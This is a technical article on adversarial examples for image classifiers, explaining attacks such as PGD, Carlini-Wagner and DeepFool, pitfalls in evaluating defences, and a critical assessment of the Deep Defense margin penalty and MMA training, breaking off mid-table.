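# DeepFool-penalty and Gaussian-noise defences against adversarial examples, and how randomised defences are evaluated

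## What are adversarial examples, and how is a defence against them tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In the standard case, a network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives the photograph a different label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

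A defence is any change to the classifier, or to its training, that is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. Two early defences are popular partly because they need little computation. The first adds a term to the training loss that favours networks whose answers DeepFool can change only with a large perturbation. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. The second trains the network on images with Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, added to every pixel. Training with noise led researchers to add noise at test time, which produced classifiers that draw new random numbers each time they label an image. The robustness figures reported for all these defences are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured. Most of the evidence comes from images, namely the handwritten digits of MNIST,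 the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and the larger photographs of ImageNet (a thousand classes).

### Classifiers, norms and budgets

Write an image as a list $x$ of pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For every class $i$ the network computes a score $Z(x)_i$, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people usually read as probabilities, and the classifier's answer $C(x)$ is the class with the largest logit. If $y$ is the true label, then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when

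$$C(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. A changed input within this budget is adversarial if the model gives any wrong answer. A *targeted* attack has to produce one particular wrong class $t$, which is harder.

The subscript $p$ indicates which norm measures the change. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ may alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. A claim of robustness has to state both the norm and the budget, because the same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values.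 If every value changes by 8/255, a common budget and about 3% of the brightness range, the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.031 and the $L_2$ distance is about 1.74. If a single value changes from 0 to 1, both distances equal 1.

Neither norm matches what people see, and real attackers have no reason to limit their changes by either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede both points in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They still favour using norms because norms are precise, and because a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Withstanding small bounded changes does not show that a classifier would withstand realistic attackers.

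The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows less and may only be able to send in images and see the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues treat white-box access as the proper test, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

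### Two ways to report robustness

The minimal perturbation $\rho(x)$ of a correctly classified image $x$ is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, or equivalently the distance from the image to the decision boundary. For an image that the model already gets wrong, $\rho(x)$ is defined as zero. Evaluators summarise these distances in one of two ways. *Robust accuracy* at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of test images with $\rho(x) > \epsilon$, which stay correctly classified whatever the attacker does within the budget. The *mean minimal perturbation* is the average of $\rho(x)$ over the test set.

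These can disagree about which of two models is better. Take four test images, with invented $L_2$ distances:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Robust accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.00 | 25% | 25% |

B is clearly better by the mean, but only because one of its four images is far from any boundary. At a budget of 0.5, A classifies all four images correctly and B only one. The median favours A (0.65 against 0.35 for B), but which is better still depends on the budget, since B does better at 1.0.

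The ranking of real models can also depend on the measure or the perturbation budget. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 models. Under DeepFool, an ensemble called ADP had a slightly larger median $L_\infty$ distance than a network with a provable guarantee (0.016 against 0.015), but a lower robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (28.7% against 32.9%). Of two of the strongest models in the benchmark, one was ahead at a budget of 0.05 and the other at 0.15. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against budget over the whole range. An attack that looks for minimal perturbations gives that curve with almost no extra computation, because one only has to sort the distances it finds.

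Nobody can compute $\rho(x)$ exactly for a network of useful size. Evaluators know only the distance at which some attack succeeded. The true distance may be smaller, so both measures, as reported, are upper bounds on robustness.

### The attacks

The *fast gradient sign method* takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to make the correct answer less likely, and moves every value by the full budget:

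$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

This would be the best possible $L_\infty$ attack if the loss were linear in the pixels, but it isn't. The gradient at $x$ can point in a direction that doesn't lead to an adversarial example, even when there are some close by in another direction. Carlini and colleagues point out that its inventors meant the method to demonstrate how linear networks are, not as a serious test of a defence.

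*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The search starts from a random point within the budget, and evaluators often repeat it from several. For an $L_2$ budget, the step uses the gradient scaled to unit length instead of its sign. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues shows how much the extra steps matter. Under the one-step attack at 8/255, the ADP ensemble and a network trained on PGD examples both had 56.0% accuracy. Under an iterated attack nearly identical to PGD, the PGD-trained network fell to 48.3% and ADP to 12.2%.

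PGD works within a fixed budget. The *Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack* looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that reaches a target class $t$, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the function $f$ is positive while some other class has a larger logit than $t$, and zero otherwise. The second term therefore pushes the image towards the target class only until $t$ has the largest logit, while the first term keeps the change small. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them, and a binary search looks for the smallest $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. With a positive $\kappa$, the attack continues until $t$ has the largest logit by a margin. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes $x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and searches over $w$. For an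 untargeted attack, one can run the targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the successful image closest to the original.

Using logits made a large difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ and found a threefold gap in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the most common suggestion in earlier work. Its gradient is very small near the original image and very large near the adversarial one, so no single value of $c$ works for the whole search.

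### Why a failed attack proves so little

A successful attack proves that the classifier gets at least one image within the budget wrong, but a failed attack might mean either that no such image exists or that the attack was bad. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Nearly every dispute over an empirical defence stems from this asymmetry.

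A defence can look far more robust than it is when it is tested only against weak attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried, which showed that the older attacks had missed examples that existed.

Such misses are usually caused by *obfuscated gradients*, which are absent, misleading or noisy, so an attack that follows them fails. Athalye and colleagues identify three causes. A defence may include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may draw random numbers, so that any one gradient reflects only one draw. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient becomes extremely small or large. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose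 papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. The encoding changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient. The attack in the paper that introduced it left the basic version with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget.

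Some symptoms reveal the problem. A one-step attack should not beat an iterated one, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Random guessing within the budget should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Success should rise with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker can then substitute a different picture. Passing these checks does not prove robustness, and neither does a good-faith effort to attack one's own defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an *adaptive* evaluation, meaning an attack designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known tools to circumvent all thirteen published defences they examined, almost all of which had such evaluations.

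### Classifiers that draw random numbers

A randomised classifier is a function $f(x; r)$ of the image $x$ and of random numbers $r$ drawn at test time, such as noise added to the pixels or inside the network. A white-box attacker knows the distribution of $r$ but cannot know the draw in advance. The standard attack therefore follows the gradient averaged over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

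Judging whether a randomised classifier is right about an image requires a convention for what counts as its answer. There are three conventions. One can take the class from a single draw, take a majority vote over many draws, or average the output probabilities over many draws and pick the class with the highest average. These can give different results for the same network and image. Suppose there are two classes and three equally likely draws, which give the correct class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. A single draw is right two times in three, and the majority vote over all three is right, but the averaged classifier is wrong because the correct class has an average probability of only 0.38.

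Voting or averaging over all possible random draws would give a fixed function of $x$ with a fixed decision boundary, so the two robustness measures would apply unchanged. In practice, evaluators can only approximate this function with finitely many draws. When each prediction uses a single draw, there is no fixed boundary, and an attack on a given image succeeds only with some probability.

So evaluators also need a rule for what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues sometimes used a strict rule that strongly favours the defender, under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong 10 times out of 10. An image that fools the classifier on 90% of draws has a 90% chance of succeeding on a single draw, but only about a 35% chance of succeeding under the ten-out-of-ten rule. Robust accuracies under the two rules are not comparable, even for the same attack on the same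 model.

### Adversarial training, the standard comparison

The defence against which researchers measure the others is adversarial training. Ordinary training picks the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

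Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly, so the training program runs PGD on every batch of images and trains on the adversarial examples it finds. Ten PGD steps, a typical number, add ten gradient computations to each update of the weights, which makes a defence that needs less computation appealing.

Adversarial training has held up better under attack than most other defences. Athalye and colleagues could not push a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network below its claimed accuracy. It kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, while most of the other defences they studied fell below 10%. Dong and colleagues also found PGD-trained models the most robust in their benchmark, even under an $L_2$ budget that the models had not been trained for.

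Results have improved a good deal since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and is meant to exclude defences that merely block gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models for an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On average, the robust models are 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

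The 75.28% is an upper bound, like any figure from an attack, but it has some independent support. *BETA*, a differently built attack in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), matched AutoAttack's results. The same work documents robust overfitting, a known weakness. In one run with ten-step PGD, robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then fell as training continued.

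New defences still tend to build on adversarial training and to be tested with the same attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a plug-in component to adversarially trained networks and tests them with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. On one small CIFAR-10 network, the component improved on adversarial training alone by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of accuracy on clean images.

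## How does a DeepFool penalty train a network, and does its robustness hold up?

A classifier is harder to fool when its decision boundary lies further from the images it classifies correctly. A DeepFool penalty is a direct way to increase that distance. At each training step, the program attacks the current batch of images with DeepFool, measures how far each image had to move before its predicted label changed, and adjusts the weights to increase those distances. The robustness gained depends on how well DeepFool measures them.

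### The DeepFool step

In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced the method to measure robustness. They wanted a fast estimate of the minimal perturbation $\rho(x)$ to compare classifiers. Most researchers now think of it simply as an attack, as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out.

Take a classifier with two classes that picks the label by the sign of a function $f(x)$, so that the boundary is the set of points where $f(x) = 0$. If $f$ is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is a flat surface at right angles to $w$, and the shortest way to reach it is to move along $w$. Moving by $t\,w$ changes $f$ by $t\,\|w\|_2^2$, so $f$ reaches zero when $t = -f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$. For a linear function $w$ is also the gradient, which gives the DeepFool step:

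$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x), \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

For example, let $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and start at $(1, 0.75)$. Then $f = 3 + 3 - 5 = 1$, and the gradient is $(3, 4)$, with length 5. The step is $-\tfrac{1}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.12, -0.16)$, which has length 0.2 and leads to $(0.88, 0.59)$, where $f = 2.64 + 2.36 - 5 = 0$. For a linear classifier, a single step gives the exact minimal perturbation, the shortest move that reaches the boundary.

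A neural network computes a curved function, so DeepFool linearises it at the current point, takes the step $r$ given by the formula above, and repeats from the new point with a fresh gradient until the label changes. The sum of the steps is the DeepFool perturbation $\Delta$, and its length is the estimate of $\rho(x)$. Since the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across it.

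With more than two classes, the current class $\hat k$ has a boundary with every other class $k$. Writing $Z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ at the current point, DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary as

$$\frac{|Z_k - Z_{\hat k}|}{\|\nabla Z_k - \nabla Z_{\hat k}\|_2}$$

and steps towards the nearest. The same reasoning works for other norms. Under $L_\infty$, the distance is $|f(x)|$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, and every pixel value moves by that amount. In the example above, both coordinates fall by 1/7, or about 0.14.

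DeepFool was fast for its time. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, it took 110 milliseconds per image, while the older optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds. It also found slightly smaller perturbations, averaging 0.20 times the length of the image, compared with 0.25 for Szegedy's method. The fast gradient sign method needed 1.0, but this comparison favours DeepFool because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the fast gradient sign method one budget for the whole test set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, while DeepFool finds a separate distance for each image.

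DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the nearest point on a curved boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the algorithm greedy and offering only their observation that the perturbations are very small in practice. For example, let $f(x) = x_2 - x_1^2$, whose boundary is a parabola, and start at $(1, 3)$. There $f = 2$ and the gradient is $(-2, 1)$, so the first step is $(0.8, -0.4)$. This leads to $(1.8, 2.6)$, where $f = -0.64$. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops and reports a distance of 0.89 (before the extra 2%). The nearest point on the parabola is only 0.70 away, so the estimate is 27% too large. Most of the error occurs because the step went past the boundary. Moving the endpoint back along the same line to the parabola reduces the distance to 0.71, and the small remaining error comes from the direction of the step.

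### Turning the attack into a training term

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, built the DeepFool distance into the training loss. They divide the length of the perturbation by the length of the image, which gives a relative distance $u_k = \|\Delta_k\|_2 / \|x_k\|_2$ for image $k$. Training then minimises

$$\sum_k \ell(x_k, y_k; \theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k \in T} e^{-c\,u_k} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k \in F} e^{\,d\,u_k},$$

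where $T$ contains the images that the network currently classifies correctly and $F$ the ones it gets wrong. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty as a whole, and $c$ and $d$ control how sharply it changes with distance.

A correctly classified image should be far from the boundary, so its penalty shrinks as $u_k$ grows. A misclassified image is on the wrong side, and pushing the boundary further away from it would reinforce the mistake. For these images, the program runs DeepFool with the true label as its target, so $u_k$ measures how far the image is from being classified correctly, and the penalty grows with that distance.

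Most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments used $c = 25$. A correctly classified image at a relative distance of 0.04 then has a penalty of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and one at 0.16 has a penalty of $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. The penalty's slope is also about 20 times steeper at 0.04 than at 0.16, so the penalty acts mainly on images close to the boundary. The value of $c$ has to suit the typical distances. On ImageNet, where relative distances are well below 0.01, Yan and colleagues set $c$ to 500.

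They first tried a linear penalty, which failed because its slope is the same at every distance. Training could keep lowering the total by pushing images that were already far from the boundary still further away. These images came to dominate the penalty, and training did little to protect the vulnerable ones. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019), analyses the linear penalty for a linear classifier with two equally large classes. In that case, the total penalty depends on the data only through the average position of each class, and the boundary that minimises it is perpendicular to the line between the two averages.

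They illustrate this with points spread over two rectangles, one for each class, centred at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Each rectangle is 6 units high and 0.02 wide. The vertical line halfway between them separates the classes perfectly, with a gap of almost 1 on either side. The linear penalty instead favours the diagonal line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, which puts about a sixth of each class on the wrong side. On MNIST images, a linear penalty also raised the error of a simple fully connected network, from 1.79% to 2.26%, while an exponential one lowered it to 0.94%.

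### Differentiating through the attack

To train with this penalty, the program has to know how each weight affects the length of $\Delta$. A DeepFool step depends on the weights through $f(x)$ and $\nabla f(x)$, and the gradient of a neural network is itself the output of a similar network. Take a classifier with one hidden layer and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero:

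$$f(x) = w_1^\top \max(W_0^\top x + b_0,\, 0) + b_1, \qquad \nabla f(x) = W_0\,(m \odot w_1).$$

Here $m$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which hidden units are active for this image, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. To compute the gradient, one starts from $w_1$, sets the entries for inactive units to zero, and multiplies by $W_0$. This amounts to running the classifier's layers in reverse order with the same weights.

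Yan and colleagues call this second half a "reverse" network. Joining it to the classifier and rescaling the output gives a module that takes in an image and produces one DeepFool step. The shifted image is passed through the module again to get the next step, and this repeats until the label changes. The repeated modules form one long network with shared weights, so standard backpropagation can compute how to change each weight to make $\Delta$ longer. Convolution and pooling layers also have reverse counterparts, so the construction works for ordinary image classifiers.

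Since $\nabla f$ is already a derivative, this requires second derivatives. Treating the gradient as a constant, so that only $f(x)$ responds to the weights, takes less computation, but training could then lengthen $\Delta$ only by raising $f$, ignoring how the gradient changes. In the 2019 paper, Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on the fully connected MNIST network, using a later version of the penalty. Treating the gradient as a constant reduced the error from 1.79% to 1.46%, and the full version reduced it to 0.90%.

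Yan and colleagues report that the full version takes 6 to 14 times as long per epoch as ordinary training and uses 2 to 4 times the memory. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps is in the same range. DeepFool needs few steps (one to three on MNIST and CIFAR-10, three to six on ImageNet), but differentiating through them adds computation. Deep Defense saved computation mainly by starting from networks that were already trained. Fine-tuning took 5 epochs on MNIST, 50 on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet 10 for one network and 1 for another. One could fine-tune a trained network on PGD examples in the same way.

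### What the penalty achieved in its authors' tests

The table gives the results for all six networks in *Deep Defense*, before and after fine-tuning with the penalty. The PGD attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues did not run PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack on the ImageNet networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Relative DeepFool distance | Mean $L_2$ distance, DeepFool | Mean $L_2$ distance, Carlini-Wagner | Accuracy under PGD |
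|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 98.31% → 98.65% | 0.111 → 0.225 | 0.81 → 1.64 | 0.84 → 1.58 | 1.19% → 33.18% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 99.02% → 99.34% | 0.205 → 0.284 | 1.48 → 2.05 | 1.40 → 1.84 | 26.17% → 64.54% |
| ConvNet (CIFAR-10) | 79.74% → 81.70% | 0.0259 → 0.0532 | 0.18 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.47 | 21.34% → 45.05% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 89.64% → 89.96% | 0.0420 → 0.0558 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 34.41% → 51.07% |
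| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 56.91% → 57.11% | 0.00298 → 0.00454 | 0.29 → 0.45 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 69.64% → 69.66% | 0.00163 → 0.00243 | 0.69 → 1.03 | – | – |

The DeepFool distance doubled for two networks and rose by a third to a half for the other four. Even after training, a perturbation with less than half a percent of the image's norm was enough to change the label of an ImageNet image.

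Clean accuracy rose every time, which is unusual because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Yan and colleagues argue that moving the boundary away from the training images reduces overfitting, as it does for older large-margin classifiers such as support vector machines. That may well be right, but some of the gain probably comes from the extra training alone. The ConvNet's clean accuracy also improved when they fine-tuned it with two rival defences, to 80.48% and 80.65%. The ImageNet gains, 0.20 and 0.02 points, are too small to mean much. The result also depends on $c$. In their LeNet tests, very small values such as 5 gave more robustness but lower clean accuracy.

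### Is the gain real?

The distance DeepFool finds is only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. This would matter less if DeepFool overestimated by about the same amount for every network, but training with the penalty adjusts the weights specifically to increase DeepFool's estimate. It can do so by moving the boundary or by making DeepFool less accurate.

A network could reduce its DeepFool penalty without moving its boundary, by becoming flat around the training images. For example, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = \tanh(2x)$ both have their boundary at zero, so the point $x = 1$ is exactly 1 away from it in either case. DeepFool calculates its step by dividing the function's value by its slope, which gives 1 for the first function. The second has levelled off by $x = 1$, with a value of 0.96 and a slope of only 0.14, so the step is 6.8. This goes far past the boundary and changes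 the label, so DeepFool stops and returns 6.8.

The best evidence against this explanation is that the networks also improved under attacks not used in their training. PGD is less affected by the problem because it uses only the sign of the gradient, so a shallow slope works as well as a steep one until rounding errors dominate. Accuracy under PGD rose on all four networks that Yan and colleagues tested. The Carlini-Wagner distances also rose, by amounts similar to the DeepFool distances. The gain on the ConvNet was 0.18 under both attacks. The gains on the two MNIST networks were somewhat smaller under Carlini-Wagner (0.74 and 0.44) than under DeepFool (0.83 and 0.57). So the boundary probably did move, though on MNIST it seems to have moved less than the DeepFool distances suggest.

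The Carlini-Wagner attack's average distances on CIFAR-10 are larger than DeepFool's, at 0.29 against 0.18 for the original ConvNet and 0.47 against 0.36 for the defended one. They should be at least as small, because the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation it can find and takes far more steps. The attack may have been poorly tuned, for instance with too few steps, or the two averages may cover different sets of images, perhaps because they treat misclassified images differently. The gap is between 0.09 and 0.11 for all eight CIFAR-10 networks that Yan and colleagues tested, including the rival defences, which suggests a systematic cause, such as a setting of the attack. If the tuning was at fault, the attack missed closer adversarial examples, and its results can't be used to check whether DeepFool missed them too.

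The PGD results are hard to compare with results from other papers because Yan and colleagues don't state their pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, less than a third of the usual 8/255. In that case 45% would be a weak result, because the PGD-trained network that Athalye and colleagues attacked, though a different network, kept 47% at a budget three times as large. But the paper's own numbers suggest that the scale wasn't 0 to 1. Dividing the ConvNet's mean $L_2$ distance by its relative distance (0.18 by 0.0259) gives a typical image length of about 7, while an image with 3,072 values around 0.5 would have a length of about 28. Their program may have subtracted the average brightness, which shortens the images and leaves the meaning of the budget unchanged. Or it may have divided all the values by four, in which case 0.01 corresponds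 to about 0.04 on the usual scale, slightly more than 8/255. The figures can be used to compare networks within the paper, but not to compare them with results from elsewhere.

The paper does not compare Deep Defense with its strongest competitor, adversarial training with PGD. The main table instead includes adversarial training on a fixed set of DeepFool examples, generated once before training. Those examples fool the original network, but they stop being the worst cases as the weights change. Yan and colleagues saw the DeepFool distance shrink during this training. Deep Defense had a clear advantage over this weak baseline on the ConvNet (45.05% against 27.08% under PGD) and a modest one on the larger Network in Network (51.07% against 45.51%). In the supplement, it also did better in most cases than adversarial training on fresh fast-gradient examples, and combining the two did better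 still.

Dong and colleagues did compare Deep Defense with networks trained on PGD examples in their CIFAR-10 benchmark, and the PGD-trained networks were the most robust. So the penalty's lead over the baselines in its own paper does not extend to standard adversarial training. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) similarly say that methods that estimate the margin by linearising the network have not achieved strong robustness. Their examples include a 2019 paper by Yan and colleagues, presumably the follow-up to Deep Defense. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that information from around a single point often gives a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary. But they were proposing a rival method, and they didn't report an attack on Deep Defense.

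### How accurate is DeepFool as a measure?

Later attacks give some idea of how far DeepFool's distances can be trusted. One of the most widely used is DDN (decoupled direction and norm), from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018). DDN uses the gradient to choose the perturbation's direction and sets its length separately. It shortens the perturbation slightly if the current image fools the network and lengthens it slightly if not. DDN therefore keeps searching back and forth across the boundary for a closer crossing, whereas DeepFool stops at the first one it finds.

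On MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner distance in 100 iterations, compared with about 54,000 for Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool came close to these results but failed to fool the network on some images. It also seemed to do worse against adversarially trained networks. This weakness is more serious because it makes DeepFool least accurate for the networks whose robustness people most want to measure. If the error grows as networks become more robust, comparing DeepFool distances will exaggerate the benefit of a defence. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also reports that DDN has higher success rates and smaller perturbations than DeepFool at a similar speed.

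The benchmark by Dong and colleagues contains an example of the error. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the ADP ensemble's accuracy under DeepFool was more than twice its accuracy under an iterated gradient attack. So more than half of the images that counted as robust under DeepFool had an adversarial example within the budget.

*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) traces part of the error to the angle at which the perturbation meets the boundary. The shortest line from the original image to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, but DeepFool's iterations reach the boundary at an angle that is not necessarily right. The paper's attack, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection that turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular. In the parabola example above, the DeepFool perturbation, once pulled back to the boundary, is 0.71 long and about 10 degrees off the perpendicular. Projecting it onto the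 perpendicular at that point shortens it to 0.70 and lands almost exactly on the nearest point.

Other common attacks besides DeepFool can also mislocate the boundary. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) compared attacks on networks trained to have small gradients with respect to the pixels, a defence closely related to the DeepFool penalty. The Carlini-Wagner attack was the most effective, followed by PGD and the fast gradient method. The paper warns that the two simpler attacks can mislocate the closest boundary. A careful evaluation of a DeepFool penalty would therefore run several properly tuned attacks that search for minimal perturbations, and keep the smallest distance found for each image.

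### Successors that enlarge the margin

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is also called its margin. Several later methods try to increase margins, but they differ in which images' margins they target. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that ordinary training increases the smallest margin in the data but greatly reduces the average margin, which makes most images easier to attack. It proposes a penalty that increases the average margin.

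In their 2019 paper, Yan and colleagues aimed instead to improve accuracy on unaltered images, which the theory they drew on ties to the smallest margin. A correctly classified image counts towards the penalty only if it has the smallest DeepFool distance of its class in the batch and is also among the closest 20% of the whole batch. The penalty keeps its exponential form. Every network they tried became more accurate, although the gains were smaller for better networks. Error fell from 1.79% to 0.90% for the fully connected network on MNIST, from 5.96% to 5.75% for the much deeper ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and from 23.85% to 23.54% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

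The margins grew much more, roughly doubling for ResNet-56 (0.16 to 0.32) and ResNet-50 (0.82 to 1.74). But Yan and colleagues measured them only with DeepFool, the attack they had trained against, and report no accuracy under attack. They concede that stronger attacks such as Carlini-Wagner estimate the margin more precisely. They justify using DeepFool on the grounds that it needs less computation and that training against it also increased the Carlini-Wagner distances in the earlier paper. This is true, subject to the reservations above about the CIFAR-10 runs.

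Yan and colleagues also needed each network to have a fixed boundary to measure, so they replaced or froze any batch normalisation layers. Many networks use these layers, which rescale each image's internal values using averages over the other images in the batch. An image's distance to the boundary can therefore depend on which other images are in the batch. A classifier that draws random numbers at test time has a more severe version of this problem.

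A third method, from *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018), uses a single linear approximation instead of DeepFool's repeated steps, and can enlarge margins at the hidden layers as well as at the input. Networks trained this way did better than ordinary ones against the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, but those attacks are too weak to show whether the networks are robust.

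MMA training (for "max-margin adversarial") is the successor with the most thorough robustness tests. Ding and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{k \in T} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - \rho(x_k)\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{k \in F} \ell(x_k, y_k; \theta).$$

A correctly classified image adds to the loss only while its margin is below a ceiling $d_{\max}$. This prevents images far from the decision boundary from dominating the loss, much as the exponential does in Deep Defense. Misclassified images contribute only the ordinary training loss.

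The main difference is that Deep Defense increases the margin by differentiating through every step of the attack, while the program does not. Ding and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, this is unnecessary. The gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is then proportional to the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta^*$, where $\delta^*$ is the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. Intuitively, if training makes the network classify that boundary point more confidently as the correct class, the boundary has to move further out. So the program only needs to find $\delta^*$ and train on the resulting image. It finds $\delta^*$ by running PGD and then searching along the line between the original image and the PGD result for the point where the label changes.

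This makes MMA a form of adversarial training in which each image has its own budget, equal to its current margin. Ding and colleagues use the same analysis to explain why a fixed budget can fail. Adversarial training increases a lower bound on an image's margin if the budget is smaller than that margin, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger, in which case the margin itself may not grow. In their $L_2$ experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of the sampled training images still had margins below 0.05 after adversarial training with a fixed budget, compared with 20.4% after MMA. They estimated these margins with 1,000 steps of DDN.

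The main $L_\infty$ results on CIFAR-10 come from attacking each network with PGD from ten random starting points and with 310 sets of examples made for other networks. An image counted as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all 320 attacks. The table compares MMA with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that has separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness.

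| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
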